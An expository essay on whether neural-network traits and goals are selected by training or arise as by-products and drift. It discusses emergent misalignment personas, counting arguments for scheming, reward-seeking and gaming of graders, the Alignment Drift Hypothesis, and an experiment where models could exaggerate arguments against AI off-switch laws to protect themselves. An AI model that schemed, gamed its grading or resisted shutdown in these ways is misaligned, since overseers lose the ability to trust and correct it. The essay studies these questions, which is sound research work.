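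Models other than Claude also show this pattern. *Worldviews in Large Language Models (2026)* sorted conversations between copies of the same model into six phases, the last two being spiritual convergence and messages made mostly of symbols. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these two phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the sorting, so its own tendencies may have affected the results.

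A slight tendency can produce a final state this striking, because each message becomes part of the input for the next. If 1 percent of opening messages are spiritual and each exchange raises the odds of a spiritual message by 30 percent, the share reaches 66 percent after 20 exchanges and 96 percent after 30. A user who asked single questions would hardly notice the tendency. The weights don't change during a conversation, so this growth is not drift in training, but it can make a small accident of training look like a large one.

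The small tendency could have several causes. Training for warmth and agreement might favor replies that affirm the previous message and go a little further, in which case the pattern would be a by-product. Asking a model to talk with a copy of itself also invites talk about minds, and human writing has a large spiritual vocabulary for that subject. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing (2025)* found a related pattern in models from three companies, which reliably claimed subjective experience when prompts kept their attention on their own processing.

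The pattern appears in models from several companies, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one random seed. Haiku and Sonnet differ despite coming from the same company, so something more specific than a company's general approach must also matter. Researchers could narrow down the causes by running the same conversations with versions of one model saved after each stage of training. They could then test the suspected reward directly by removing it and rerunning the stage at which the pattern appeared.

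### Machinery inherited from pretraining

Writing as a hostile character or a mystic takes a consistent tone, a set of opinions and an idea of what such a person would say next. Pretraining would favor these abilities because they help a model predict text. They would be impressive examples of unselected complexity if they had appeared only because of 6,000 examples of bad code or a reward for friendliness.

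Pretraining rewards accurate predictions of human text, and much of that text depends on who is writing or speaking. Suppose one word in 1,000 comes from a spiteful character, and recognizing the character doubles the probability that the model gives to the right word. The average loss per word then falls by (ln 2)/1,000, or about 0.0007. Gradient descent adjusts the weights even for gains this small, so training on a huge collection of text can build mechanisms for predicting many characters, including rare ones. Evans told Qureshi that the experiment with Hitler's biography also worked with early American presidents, who appear online far less often than Hitler does.

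In Sober's terms, pretraining selected for predicting what such characters write, not for an assistant that behaves like them. Later training can redirect the machinery with a small change, which is why a few thousand examples, or even a score, can have such elaborate effects. Biological structures also take on new uses this way, and the new use does not explain how the structure got its parts.

Human writing contains almost every human trait, so a precedent for a model's behavior is easy to find there and is only weak evidence of where the behavior came from. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models (2024)* identified ideas from Hinduism, Buddhism, Gnosticism and many other traditions in spiritual conversations with an earlier Claude model. This shows where the vocabulary came from, but not why later models use it so readily. The human interviewer's prompts also strongly shaped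 those earlier conversations.

There is better evidence about where emergent misalignment comes from. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace (2026)* identified a set of internal directions related to personas before any misaligned fine-tuning. It then intervened on those directions, using random directions as a control, and found that they help cause the misalignment. Since the directions existed before the fine-tuning, the bad examples can't have created them.

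### What remains for drift to explain

Chance seems to affect when an inherited persona appears. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment but added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, to give the model an innocent reason for its answers. They trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds. Without the instruction, nine of the models claimed to be Hitler almost never or only occasionally. The researchers then tried a harmless instruction that none of the models had seen, "When roleplaying, be funny!" Some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did up to 90 percent of the time.

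The training data selected for the persona but did not determine how broad its trigger should be. As with the copies of BERT, the random seed determined this, and the difference in behavior was very large. The experiment can't distinguish neutral drift from other chance effects, such as the order of the examples early in training. In either case, chance affected the conditions under which the persona appeared but did not create it.

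Drift can also occur when a model's answers are reused as training data. If a developer trains each new model on 10,000 answers from the previous one, a phrase that the previous model uses in 1 percent of its answers will appear in about 100 of them, give or take 10. A phrase that it uses in one answer in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of not appearing at all and a 26 percent chance of appearing at least twice. Over several generations of models, rare phrases could become more or less common by chance, much as gene variants do in a small population.

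This kind of luck might have produced some of the first mentions of goblins, since a reward can strengthen only words that a model already writes. It could also explain other verbal habits that nobody can trace to a reward. But a phrase that spreads this way is a single habit, and its parts don't need to depend on one another.

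## Could a model's goals be unselected?

Verbal habits that spread by luck usually do little harm. A lasting goal could do much more harm, because a capable model would look for ways to achieve it even in situations its developers never tested. A model has a goal if it has a stable tendency to choose actions it expects to lead to a certain outcome. This takes elaborate machinery, because the model has to understand its situation, predict what different actions would cause, compare the results and adjust when a plan fails.

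Training rewards this machinery because it helps with almost any task, but training may not determine which outcome the machinery is used to pursue. If it doesn't, a model could end up with an arbitrary goal even if no process builds complexity that no objective selected for.

### One planner, two goals

In *Scheming AIs*, a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2023) calls the two parts the "goal-achieving engine" and the "goal slot". If they are cleanly separate, changing the goal in the slot directs the whole engine toward the new goal.

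Suppose a planner gives each plan a score of c × (coins collected) + r × (red objects collected) and picks the plan with the highest score. In training, every coin is red and no other object is. A plan that collects five coins scores 5(c + r) and a plan that collects three scores 3(c + r), so any planner with a positive c + r prefers the five-coin plan. A planner with c = 0.8 and r = 0.2 makes the same choices as one with c = 0.2 and r = 0.8, and both earn the same reward.

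Later the planners encounter coins that aren't red. One plan now yields six plain coins and one red ball, and another yields one plain coin and six red balls. The first planner scores these plans 5 and 2, and the second scores them 2 and 5, so they choose different plans. Training selected for everything that lets the planners list plans, predict their results and compare them. The only thing it didn't determine was the difference between c and r, which is a single number, like the leftover difference in the two-weight network.

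A pretrained language model already has a concept of paperclips, because the concept helps it predict text. A goal of making paperclips can reuse that concept, and picking one concept out of a million takes only about 20 bits of information, since 2^20 is about a million. The goal may therefore add little complexity, even if it seems more complicated than a difference between two numbers. Carlsmith similarly points out that any capable model will need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values, whatever its goals are. Goals then differ in complexity mainly in how the model uses a concept.

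Something like this happens in small trained agents. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach an object in a maze, then made them choose between an object of the same color and one of the same shape. The agents mostly followed color. Researchers who later trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze concluded that each had learned to detect the object through one color channel of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary and could change with a new random seed. About one run in 500 produced an unusual preference. These agents are far simpler than language models, and relying on one color channel is as much a shortcut in perception as a goal.

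### Do networks have goal slots?

The planner has a separate place for its goal only because the example was built that way. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that training produces anything similar. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that full separation is inefficient. A network that specializes can take shortcuts, but a fully separated one would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case another goal needed it.

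Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a goal is a real object inside a model which explains its behavior. In their view, a model learns many habits that particular situations trigger, and people sometimes find it convenient to summarize those habits as a goal. They describe a hospital system that asks a language model for plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. If the system searched through more plans, it would find ones that happen to get extreme scores, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It wouldn't become cunning about avoiding lawsuits. So even a system's explicit internal objective can be a poor guide to what it does.

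Carlsmith also doubts that goals and skills separate cleanly. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away. During that time, a machine adjusts every neuron in the altruist's brain to favor better stacking. If goals and skills were separate, the altruist would come back with the same values and a great talent for stacking bricks. Carlsmith thinks the altruist would more likely come to love good brickwork for its own sake.

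Messy goals leave less room for arbitrary content. If a goal consists of thousands of habits that each earned reward, then training selected for most of the goal's content. An unrelated goal in the same form would need thousands of coordinated changes, which would almost never happen by chance. Arbitrary goals can therefore arise easily only in a model that has something like a slot for a goal, and there they involve very little complexity.

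Language models seem to fall somewhere in between. Much of a model's machinery serves many purposes, since one sentence from a user can switch it from fixing a program to planning a wedding. Training favored this flexibility because developers reward models for following many kinds of instructions. Millidge's point about cost is weaker for a system that has to be general anyway. But a goal given in a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt, and the ease of changing it doesn't show that the weights hold a lasting goal in the same form.

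### What reward strengthens

Reward in reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that it is therefore a mistake to expect a trained model to want reward, even though textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as producing agents that maximize it. If a robot receives reward for throwing away trash, and the computations behind its actions are about trash, then training strengthens those computations. Computations about reward can grow stronger only if they were already influencing what the robot did. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds less like something a model would want.

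Selecting agents for high reward also doesn't imply that they will aim at reward. If the object that earns reward is the only red thing in the training environment, selection equally favors agents that reach the object and agents that reach red things. Fodor's polar bears, which were white and matched their surroundings, raise the same problem. Sober's answer works here too. If an agent's choices depend on redness, its response to redness caused the reward, so training selected for that response. But training did not select for responding to redness *rather than* to the object, because no reward depended on that difference.

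Turner limited the argument to one family of reinforcement learning methods and had not yet analyzed models that start from pretraining. This gap proved important because language models are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already produce thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this and considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that pursues reward above all else.

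Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has warned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If gaming the grader earns high scores, training selects for it directly, whether the model's goal is the score itself or it has only learned tricks that raise the score. The danger therefore doesn't depend on drift or on arbitrary goals.

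### Motivations that get themselves selected

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) combine these ideas in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence the model's actions, and predict that a pattern will gain influence to the extent that the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. They define a motivation as a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to some outcome.

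Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second model. Wanting to pass the correct tests is useful but not optimal, because the model could earn more by also passing the faulty tests and pleasing the second model. Three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum:

| Motivation | Why it earns high reward | What training leaves open |
|---|---|---|
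| Fitness-seeking | It aims at reward or at something closely tied to being selected | Which of these closely tied things it aims at |
| Scheming | It aims at a long-term outcome, and doing well now helps it gain the power to bring that about | Almost everything about the outcome |
| A kludge | Many narrow drives add up to high-scoring behavior | What the drives add up to in new situations |

A schemer that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would both try to do well in training. Because having an ambitious long-term goal motivates good performance, training can select for having *some* such goal without selecting for paperclips in particular.

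When several motivations score equally well, Mallen and Shlegeris say the outcome depends on what they call implicit priors, which cover every influence other than selection on behavior. Pretraining is probably the most important one today. They note that many current models likely finish reinforcement learning without learning certain ways to cheat because they never tried them. Simplicity and speed may also matter, as may the chance that a model that pursues reward only as a means comes to value it for its own sake.

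Selection shifts the odds between possible motivations much as evidence shifts the odds between hypotheses in Bayesian updating. Suppose pretraining makes an honest motivation 1,000 times as likely as a cheating one, and each update multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.01. The two become equally likely after about 700 updates. But if both motivations lead to the same behavior in training, each update multiplies the odds by 1, and the outcome depends only on the prior from pretraining, however long training lasts.

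This prior isn't a known, fixed set of odds. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the outcome of training may depend heavily on the path it takes. For example, a model that gets caught cheating a few times early on may never try a subtler form of cheating that would have been rewarded. In that case, the model's final motivations depend on a long series of accidents, and their method predicts little. The method also mostly leaves out the effects of a model reflecting on its own values, which, according to a 2026 clarification, might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations.

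### Contraception and dogs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known argument that training won't produce the goals developers intend, in a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Evolution favored humans who passed on their genes, yet people happily use contraception. By analogy, gradient descent on human-chosen rewards could produce a mind that wants something its developers would find bizarre. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, their thesis is that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The reply objects that the book offers an extended metaphor instead of a theory that can be tested against data.

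Contraception is an odd example of an unselected goal, because selection favored the appetite for sex, which produced children in ancestral conditions. The appetite persisted when contraception let people satisfy it without having children. The analogy therefore supports the claim that a goal can diverge from the objective that selected it, but not the stronger claim that selection leaves goals to chance.

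Some critics think selective breeding is a better comparison. Breeders, like developers, choose both the environment and the traits they reward, and over thousands of years they turned wolves into animals that mostly like people and rarely attack them. On this view, faulting a language model for not maximizing reward everywhere is as misleading as faulting a dog for not maximizing its number of descendants. Gradient descent also has advantages over breeding. It adjusts every weight in a useful direction instead of relying on chance mutations, and a network can represent a concept like human welfare, which a genome can't.

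The reply weakens the case for bizarre goals, but breeding gives less control than the reply suggests. Silver foxes bred for tameness acquired several traits that their breeders hadn't selected for. Breeders can also judge an animal only in the conditions they observe. Nobody has bred dogs for how they would treat people if they were far more intelligent than us, and their friendliness now doesn't show how they would behave then. Finally, a model could represent human welfare without caring about it.

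### Are there more bad goals than good ones?

The table's second row suggests another argument, called the counting argument. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. If a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins during each training task, a non-schemer must want something quite specific, such as coins, reward or a close correlate. A schemer could want paperclips, staples, happiness or nearly anything else over the long term. The models that would get high reward therefore include far more schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

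Carlsmith does not fully accept the counting argument in this strict form. Suppose there are 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer. If each training step can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps of pressure against scheming would cancel that advantage, and large training runs have far more steps than that. There may well be such pressure, because a schemer has to put effort into working out why it should cooperate and whether to stop yet. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, in which the variety of possible schemers is a reason to take scheming seriously but doesn't translate directly into a probability. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith in 2023 put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a model that is somewhat better than human, has coherent goals, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods on long, realistic tasks.

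Belrose and Pope respond with a parody of the counting argument. Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to answer the remaining problems has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these ways get almost every remaining problem wrong. By the logic of counting, a network that fits the training problems should fail at new ones, yet networks do learn to add. Wider networks can represent even more wrong functions, but they usually generalize better.

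The wrong solutions also exist in practice. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit the training set but do badly on new examples, and found such networks close to the good ones that ordinary training reaches. The bad networks got under 53 percent of new examples right, where guessing would get 50 percent, while the ordinary network got 98.5 percent. Belrose and Pope conclude that both counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility equal probability unless there is a reason to favor some. That principle gives contradictory answers when the possibilities are divided up differently.

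This is a strong objection to treating a count of goals as a probability, but weaker evidence that training avoids schemers. A network that fails at addition can be detected on the first new problem, whereas a schemer would, by definition, do well on new problems of the same kind. The 100 copies of BERT all reached nearly the same accuracy on ordinary new examples but still gave different answers about the doctor and the lawyer, so good generalization within a task evidently doesn't determine behavior outside it.

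### Counting weights instead of functions

Some defenders of counting arguments reply that the parody counts functions when it should count settings of the weights. Training moves through settings of the weights, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

A simple example is a single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 is above zero and 0 otherwise. It always outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, which leaves eight conceivable sets of answers to the other three input combinations. These sets are not equally likely if the weights are independent random numbers from the same distribution, with positive and negative values equally common. Both weights are negative a quarter of the time, and the neuron then always outputs 0. Both are positive another quarter of the time, and it then outputs 1 for all three combinations. Four other sets have a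 probability of 1/8 each, as all eight would if they were equally likely, and the last two never occur.

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and their colleagues have argued that in larger networks this unevenness favors simple functions. A toy case illustrates one reason. Suppose a network has 30 weights, each with two possible values. A function that needs particular values for 10 of them leaves 20 free, so 2^20 settings produce it. A function that needs particular values for 20 has only 2^10 settings. Drawing weights at random would therefore produce the simpler function about 1,000 times as often.

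Carlsmith discusses a more general result, the Levin bound. It limits the probability of drawing a function f to about

2^(−K(f)), up to a constant factor,

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. Adding ten bits to the shortest program lowers this ceiling by a factor of about 1,000. Carlsmith suspects that the bound is nearly trivial, because it seems to hold for any way of drawing the weights, and finds the experiments more convincing. In these, randomly weighted networks produced simple functions more often when researchers measured simplicity by how far a function's outputs could be compressed.

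A bias toward simplicity helps explain why networks learn to add, but its implications for goals are less clear. A schemer could have whatever long-term goal is simplest, while a non-schemer needs a specific and perhaps complicated one. Carlsmith expects the schemer's advantage to be small, since both need the same concepts, and guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer must do is a larger disadvantage. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer would have to change its behavior completely in response to subtle cues.

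Even if simplicity did favor scheming, runs with different seeds should tend toward similar simple goals. The content of those goals would then reflect an optimizer bias, rather than being arbitrary in the way a leftover is. If weight decay made the goals simple, training would have selected for their simplicity.

### Can a goal drift once it stops mattering?

A model's goal can drift if changes to it no longer affect the model's performance. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out that this should happen to schemers. If a model does well in training because it wants paperclips later, changing its goal from paperclips to staples wouldn't alter its reward. The goal could "float around" among all those that motivate the same behavior. If cooperating with training won't preserve its goal, a schemer has less reason to cooperate.

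A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog suggests that such a goal would approach the simplest one that reliably motivates the behavior, wherever it started. Small changes that made the goal simpler would tend to last because they would free capacity for other uses, and changes that made it motivate the behavior more reliably would tend to last because they would raise the reward.

A third possibility is that the goal doesn't change at all. If its content has no effect on what the model writes in training, it would stay fixed, like the difference between w1 and w2, because gradient noise can't change it and weight decay is too slow at the learning rates typical of reinforcement learning. In a real network, a goal is unlikely to stay completely fixed, because it shares weights with other things that training keeps changing. Those changes could alter the goal as a side effect, in a direction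 that neither drift nor simplicity would predict.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) examine the most developed proposal about drifting goals, which they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. Modifications include any change to the model, including changes to a long-term memory.

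They introduce it with an analogy to entropy. A warm pot in a cold room is an unusual arrangement of heat, and random motion gradually replaces it with a more ordinary one. An aligned model is an unusual arrangement of weights, so random changes to them should tend to make it less aligned. A burner can keep the pot warm only while its fuel lasts. Selection for alignment may also run out, because a fixed test stops being informative once training has led the model to exploit its weaknesses.

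Clymer and colleagues then raise a good objection to their own analogy. Models that fail the tests get corrected, so drift would have to lead to misalignment that stays hidden, which is also unusual. For the argument to work, hidden misalignment must occupy a much larger region of weight space than alignment does, a path of low loss must connect the two regions, and long training must tend to end in the larger one. This is the counting argument with two extra conditions, and they know of no experiments that test any of the three.

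They also simulated a population of 10,000 agents. Each agent began aligned, with its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step and a fixed trait that determined whether its misalignment would be detectable. The simulation removed detectable misaligned agents and replaced them with aligned ones, whose traits it copied from the current population. Alignment fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the agents that became misaligned fastest were mostly removed first.

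After t steps, the remaining agents typically need about t more steps to drift, so roughly one in t drifts at the next step. Adding up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on gives about 5.2 changes per agent after 100 steps and 9.8 after 10,000. If 1 percent of these changes permanently escaped notice, about 5 percent of agents would be misaligned after 100 steps and 10 percent after 10,000. Hidden misalignment built up much faster when few agents in the starting population had a very low probability of drifting. In a separate simulation of gradient descent with four parameters, alignment collapsed when the test could become unreliable without reducing the model's performance, but not when making it unreliable reduced performance enough.

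Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, modeled successive generations of AI models, each with a set of beliefs. Every belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world, and only the test score affects which models have descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its test score is positive and its true value negative. When the two numbers are drawn from a bell curve with correlation ρ, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

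1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π,

which is 25 percent for ρ = 0 and about 10 percent for ρ = 0.8. With no correlation, selection raised the share to 35 percent. With a perfect correlation, it fell to zero. How strictly the simulation selected made little difference to the final share.

Random changes to the beliefs let selection reach much higher test scores, but under strict selection the beliefs' true value ended slightly lower. Updating the tests to target common deceptive beliefs also lowered true value when Eicher tried it on its own. Combining updated tests, steadily more accurate evaluation and random changes to beliefs raised true value and cut the share of deceptive beliefs by about 9 percentage points, with no significant change in test scores.

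Selection in this simulation favors the harmful beliefs for their test scores, and the harm is a by-product, so the beliefs don't arise from drift alone. They also add up independently, without the dependencies that would make them complex. Eicher's model is more informative about how developers choose which models to build on than about what gradient descent does inside a single model.

### What fine-tuning does to real models

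Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3-70B-Instruct on ordinary instructions and answers that neither encouraged nor discouraged alignment. They then gave it emails that made it choose between acting properly and protecting itself or its power. One email asked for technical arguments against a law requiring off-switches for AI, and the model could answer honestly or exaggerate to protect its own freedom to operate.

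The Llama model hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini changed more, but its misaligned choices became more common and then less common, which steady drift would not produce. Clymer and colleagues could not explain the difference and called the results inconclusive.

They think the hypothesis is probably false of current language model agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not trained to be honest or harmless, yet its reasoning looks mostly benign. Most of the misalignment they have seen resembles personas from pretraining or behavior that reinforcement learning rewarded, which is consistent with how emergent misalignment arises. They leave open whether more capable systems will drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies a different kind of change, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal over a long task. Training doesn't cause that drift,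 because the model's weights stay the same throughout the task.

Fine-tuning on benign data can nonetheless weaken safety training. Clymer and colleagues cite an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which it removed some of a model's alignment training. If the data contain no harmful requests, the loss doesn't depend on whether the model would refuse one, and training can accidentally alter its refusals by changing weights they share with other behavior.

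Accidental changes would weaken refusals on average even if they pushed equally in both directions, because a behavior that is already close to perfect has much more room to get worse than to improve. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, which corresponds to a logit of about 4.6. Raising the logit by 3 brings the rate to 99.95 percent, and lowering it by 3 brings the rate to 83 percent. The average of the two is about 91 percent.

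A ratchet requires this kind of bias toward damage, which gradient descent otherwise lacks. But a model that stops refusing may just be behaving more like its pretrained version, without having gained a goal. To test for new goals, researchers could fine-tune many copies of a model on the same harmless data with different seeds. Copies that had only lost safety training should all change in much the same way, while copies that had drifted toward new goals should each start to favor a different outcome consistently across unrelated tasks.

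## How can a by-product be told from something training selected?

Comparing copies trained with different seeds is one of several ways to investigate where a trait came from. Most researchers who look inside networks study a single model after training. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra argues that this invites just-so stories, plausible accounts of what a structure is for that ignore how it developed. For example, the way cuckoos evolved suggests that a bird feeding a cuckoo's chick was probably tricked into it, but Europeans once thought the bird was showing hospitality to an honored guest.

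Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that a model is a snapshot of a training process, and that a science of AI should explain why training produced a behavior. They say a good theory of training should help developers predict a property before a run ends, intervene while the run is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Saphra also says that causal claims require interventions as well as observations of training, just as research on antibiotic resistance requires exposing bacteria to antibiotics.

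### What ablation can and can't show

If a model gets worse when researchers disable a part, they usually conclude that the model uses that part. But this doesn't show why the part arose, because later training can make the model depend on a part that began as a by-product.

Ablation can also mislead us about whether a part is currently useful. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that if switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may be important for French, or it may just interact strongly with the rest of the model. Suppose one vestigial part adds 5 to a signal and another subtracts 5. Together they have no net effect, but removing only one distorts the signal.

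Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a case where ablation and observation supported different conclusions. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In every training example, a model could get the right answer either by counting the two kinds of parenthesis or by checking that they were properly nested. The string ")(" separates the two rules, because the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

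Some models had attention heads that tracked nesting errors, and these models usually followed the nesting rule on strings where the rules gave different answers. But ablation showed that some of these heads pushed the models away from the rule. Having such heads was therefore good evidence that a model would follow the rule, even though not all of the heads helped it do so. The effect that removing a head had on familiar strings also only weakly predicted its effect on unfamiliar ones.

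### When did the trait appear?

During training, developers can save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints. If a structure performs some function, the two should appear at about the same time. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found this pattern in BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. Some of its attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Right afterwards, the model improved at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

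Combining checkpoints with ablation gives stronger evidence. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a study of how small models learn to distinguish meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Certain attention heads began to attend to the informative adjective just as the models began to separate the meanings. Disabling those heads before then had no effect, but disabling them afterwards did more harm than disabling randomly chosen heads. The harm was only partial, especially in larger models, where several heads did similar work.

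Timing alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because many things change at once during training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked features through 32 checkpoints of two models from the open Pythia family. Most of the features began to form around step 1,000, about when Trott's models began to separate word meanings, so two unrelated developments could easily coincide at that point.

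Later in training, a smooth loss curve can hide many sudden improvements. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found them by splitting the loss by example and by direction in weight space. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, this method showed when the model learned to carry a digit, which the loss curves of individual examples did not show. With so many improvements, a researcher can probably find one that coincides with the appearance of almost any structure.

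Checkpoints are particularly useful for finding vestiges. A few of Li and colleagues' models judged unfamiliar strings only by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. That rule gets 75 percent of ordinary examples right, but these models scored at least 99 percent on them, so they must have used another rule there. Checkpoints showed that similar models often went through a phase that looked like the first-symbol rule. Li and colleagues suggest that the circuit behind this rule helped early in training and that the models later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar inputs. The rule governed judgments of unfamiliar strings only in one-layer models trained without weight decay.

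If this is right, training selected for this disposition at first and then stopped selecting for it. Someone who examined only the finished models and their objective would struggle to explain it.

### Preventing a structure from forming

Researchers can test whether a model needed a structure by adding a penalty that keeps it from forming. Chen and colleagues penalized or rewarded attention to grammatically related words in BERT, with these results after 100,000 steps:

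| Attention to grammatically related words | Loss on hidden words | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Penalizing the structure throughout training made the model worse, as expected if training had selected for it. But penalizing it only briefly, early in training, slightly lowered the loss, although this advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think the structure competes with another useful strategy, which a model can learn sooner if the structure develops later.

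Gradient descent follows the current slope of the loss, so it can strengthen a structure that helps now but hurts performance later. Briefly penalizing that structure can then improve the model even though training selected for it. So if a model improves without a structure, that doesn't prove the structure was a by-product. The conclusion can also depend on when the penalty is applied, as it did for class-selective neurons.

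Penalizing attention to related words can also harm the model by making the information in those words harder to use. A useful control would penalize attention to an equal number of randomly chosen words. Chen and colleagues also found that lifting the penalty during a sudden change in the model's strategy did more damage than lifting it before or after.

### What new seeds can separate

A trait that appears with every random seed is unlikely to be an accident if there are enough runs. A trait with a 50% chance of appearing in each run will appear in three out of three runs one time in eight, but in ten out of ten only about one time in 1,000.

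A trait that recurs across training runs wasn't necessarily selected for, because by-products and optimizer biases recur too. To detect an optimizer bias, researchers can change the optimizer or the architecture while keeping the objective the same. Training may also have selected for a trait that varies with the random seed, such as the strategies that different copies of BERT learned.

Varying the starting weights and the data order separately can help distinguish a leftover from drift. A leftover should depend on the starting weights, while drift, the noise from random batches, should depend on the data order. Li and colleagues varied both, using five sets of starting weights and three data orders for each type of model. Starting weights and data order can also interact, as in Yang and Park's models of cities, and then neither alone predicts the result.

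Comparing training runs that are otherwise alike can also help test whether a structure explains a behavior. If the two occur together across many runs, they are probably linked. Chen and colleagues found no such correlation across runs between BERT's grammatical attention and its abilities, even though suppressing that attention harmed those abilities. Perhaps every normal run developed enough of the structure that having more made no difference.

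Runs can also differ just because some learn more slowly. For example, one of Juneja and colleagues' clusters of text classifiers might have been an earlier stage of another. Saphra, who worked on that study, reports that models near the center of a cluster usually became more firmly attached to it at later checkpoints, although some moved to the better cluster.

### Which updates lowered the loss?

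The methods above test the effects of a structure or a training run. A more direct approach asks which changes to the weights improved the objective. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced loss-change allocation, which divides each step's change in the loss among the weights:

contribution of a weight = slope of the loss × change in the weight

The slope comes from the whole training set, and a negative contribution means the weight's movement lowered the loss. In the first step of the two-weight network, both slopes are −0.6 and both weights rise by 0.06, so each contributes −0.036. The total is −0.072, but the loss falls by only about 0.065 because the slopes become shallower during the step. Using the average slope over the step corrects this. Without that correction, the formula overstated the total fall in the loss by about 1,190 percent in one image network.

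In that network, only about 51 percent of the weights helped lower the loss in an average step. Over all of training, changes to the first and last layers raised the loss. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values lowered the final training loss. Lan and colleagues suspected that this layer was reacting too late to changes elsewhere in the network, and it began to help when they trained it on more recent gradients. Training can therefore make large changes to part of a network that don't improve the objective.

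This method could help identify neutral drift, because movement along a flat direction contributes nothing to the loss. It is less helpful with by-products, because it attributes changes in loss to weights rather than traits. When w1 rises in the two-weight network, it lowers the loss and also changes the untrained response to the input (1, 0). The calculation gives the same result whichever effect a researcher is interested in. Kangaslahti and colleagues' version can measure movement in any direction and its effect on single examples, but it can't separate two traits that depend on exactly the same movement. Separating them would require new training data in which the traits occur independently.

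The calculation also takes a lot of compute, since it requires gradients over the full training set at every step. Lan and colleagues applied it only to small image networks.

Data attribution methods estimate which training examples are most responsible for a behavior. Biderman and colleagues distinguish methods that estimate an example's average effect across retraining runs with shuffled data from those that estimate its effect in the actual training run. If a trait depends on the seed, an example could have a large effect in one run and almost none on average.

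A training example can also cause a trait that training didn't select for. In subliminal learning, attribution could correctly trace a student model's preference for owls to the lists of numbers it was trained on, but the preference would still be a by-product.

### Would a random network look the same?

Researchers should check that training produced a structure before asking why it did. They can apply the method that found the structure to a null model, such as a network with random weights, and see whether the structure appears there too.

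Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained and random networks using sparse autoencoders, which separate mixed features. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to predict where the feature would be active. In many cases, especially in larger models, the predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones.

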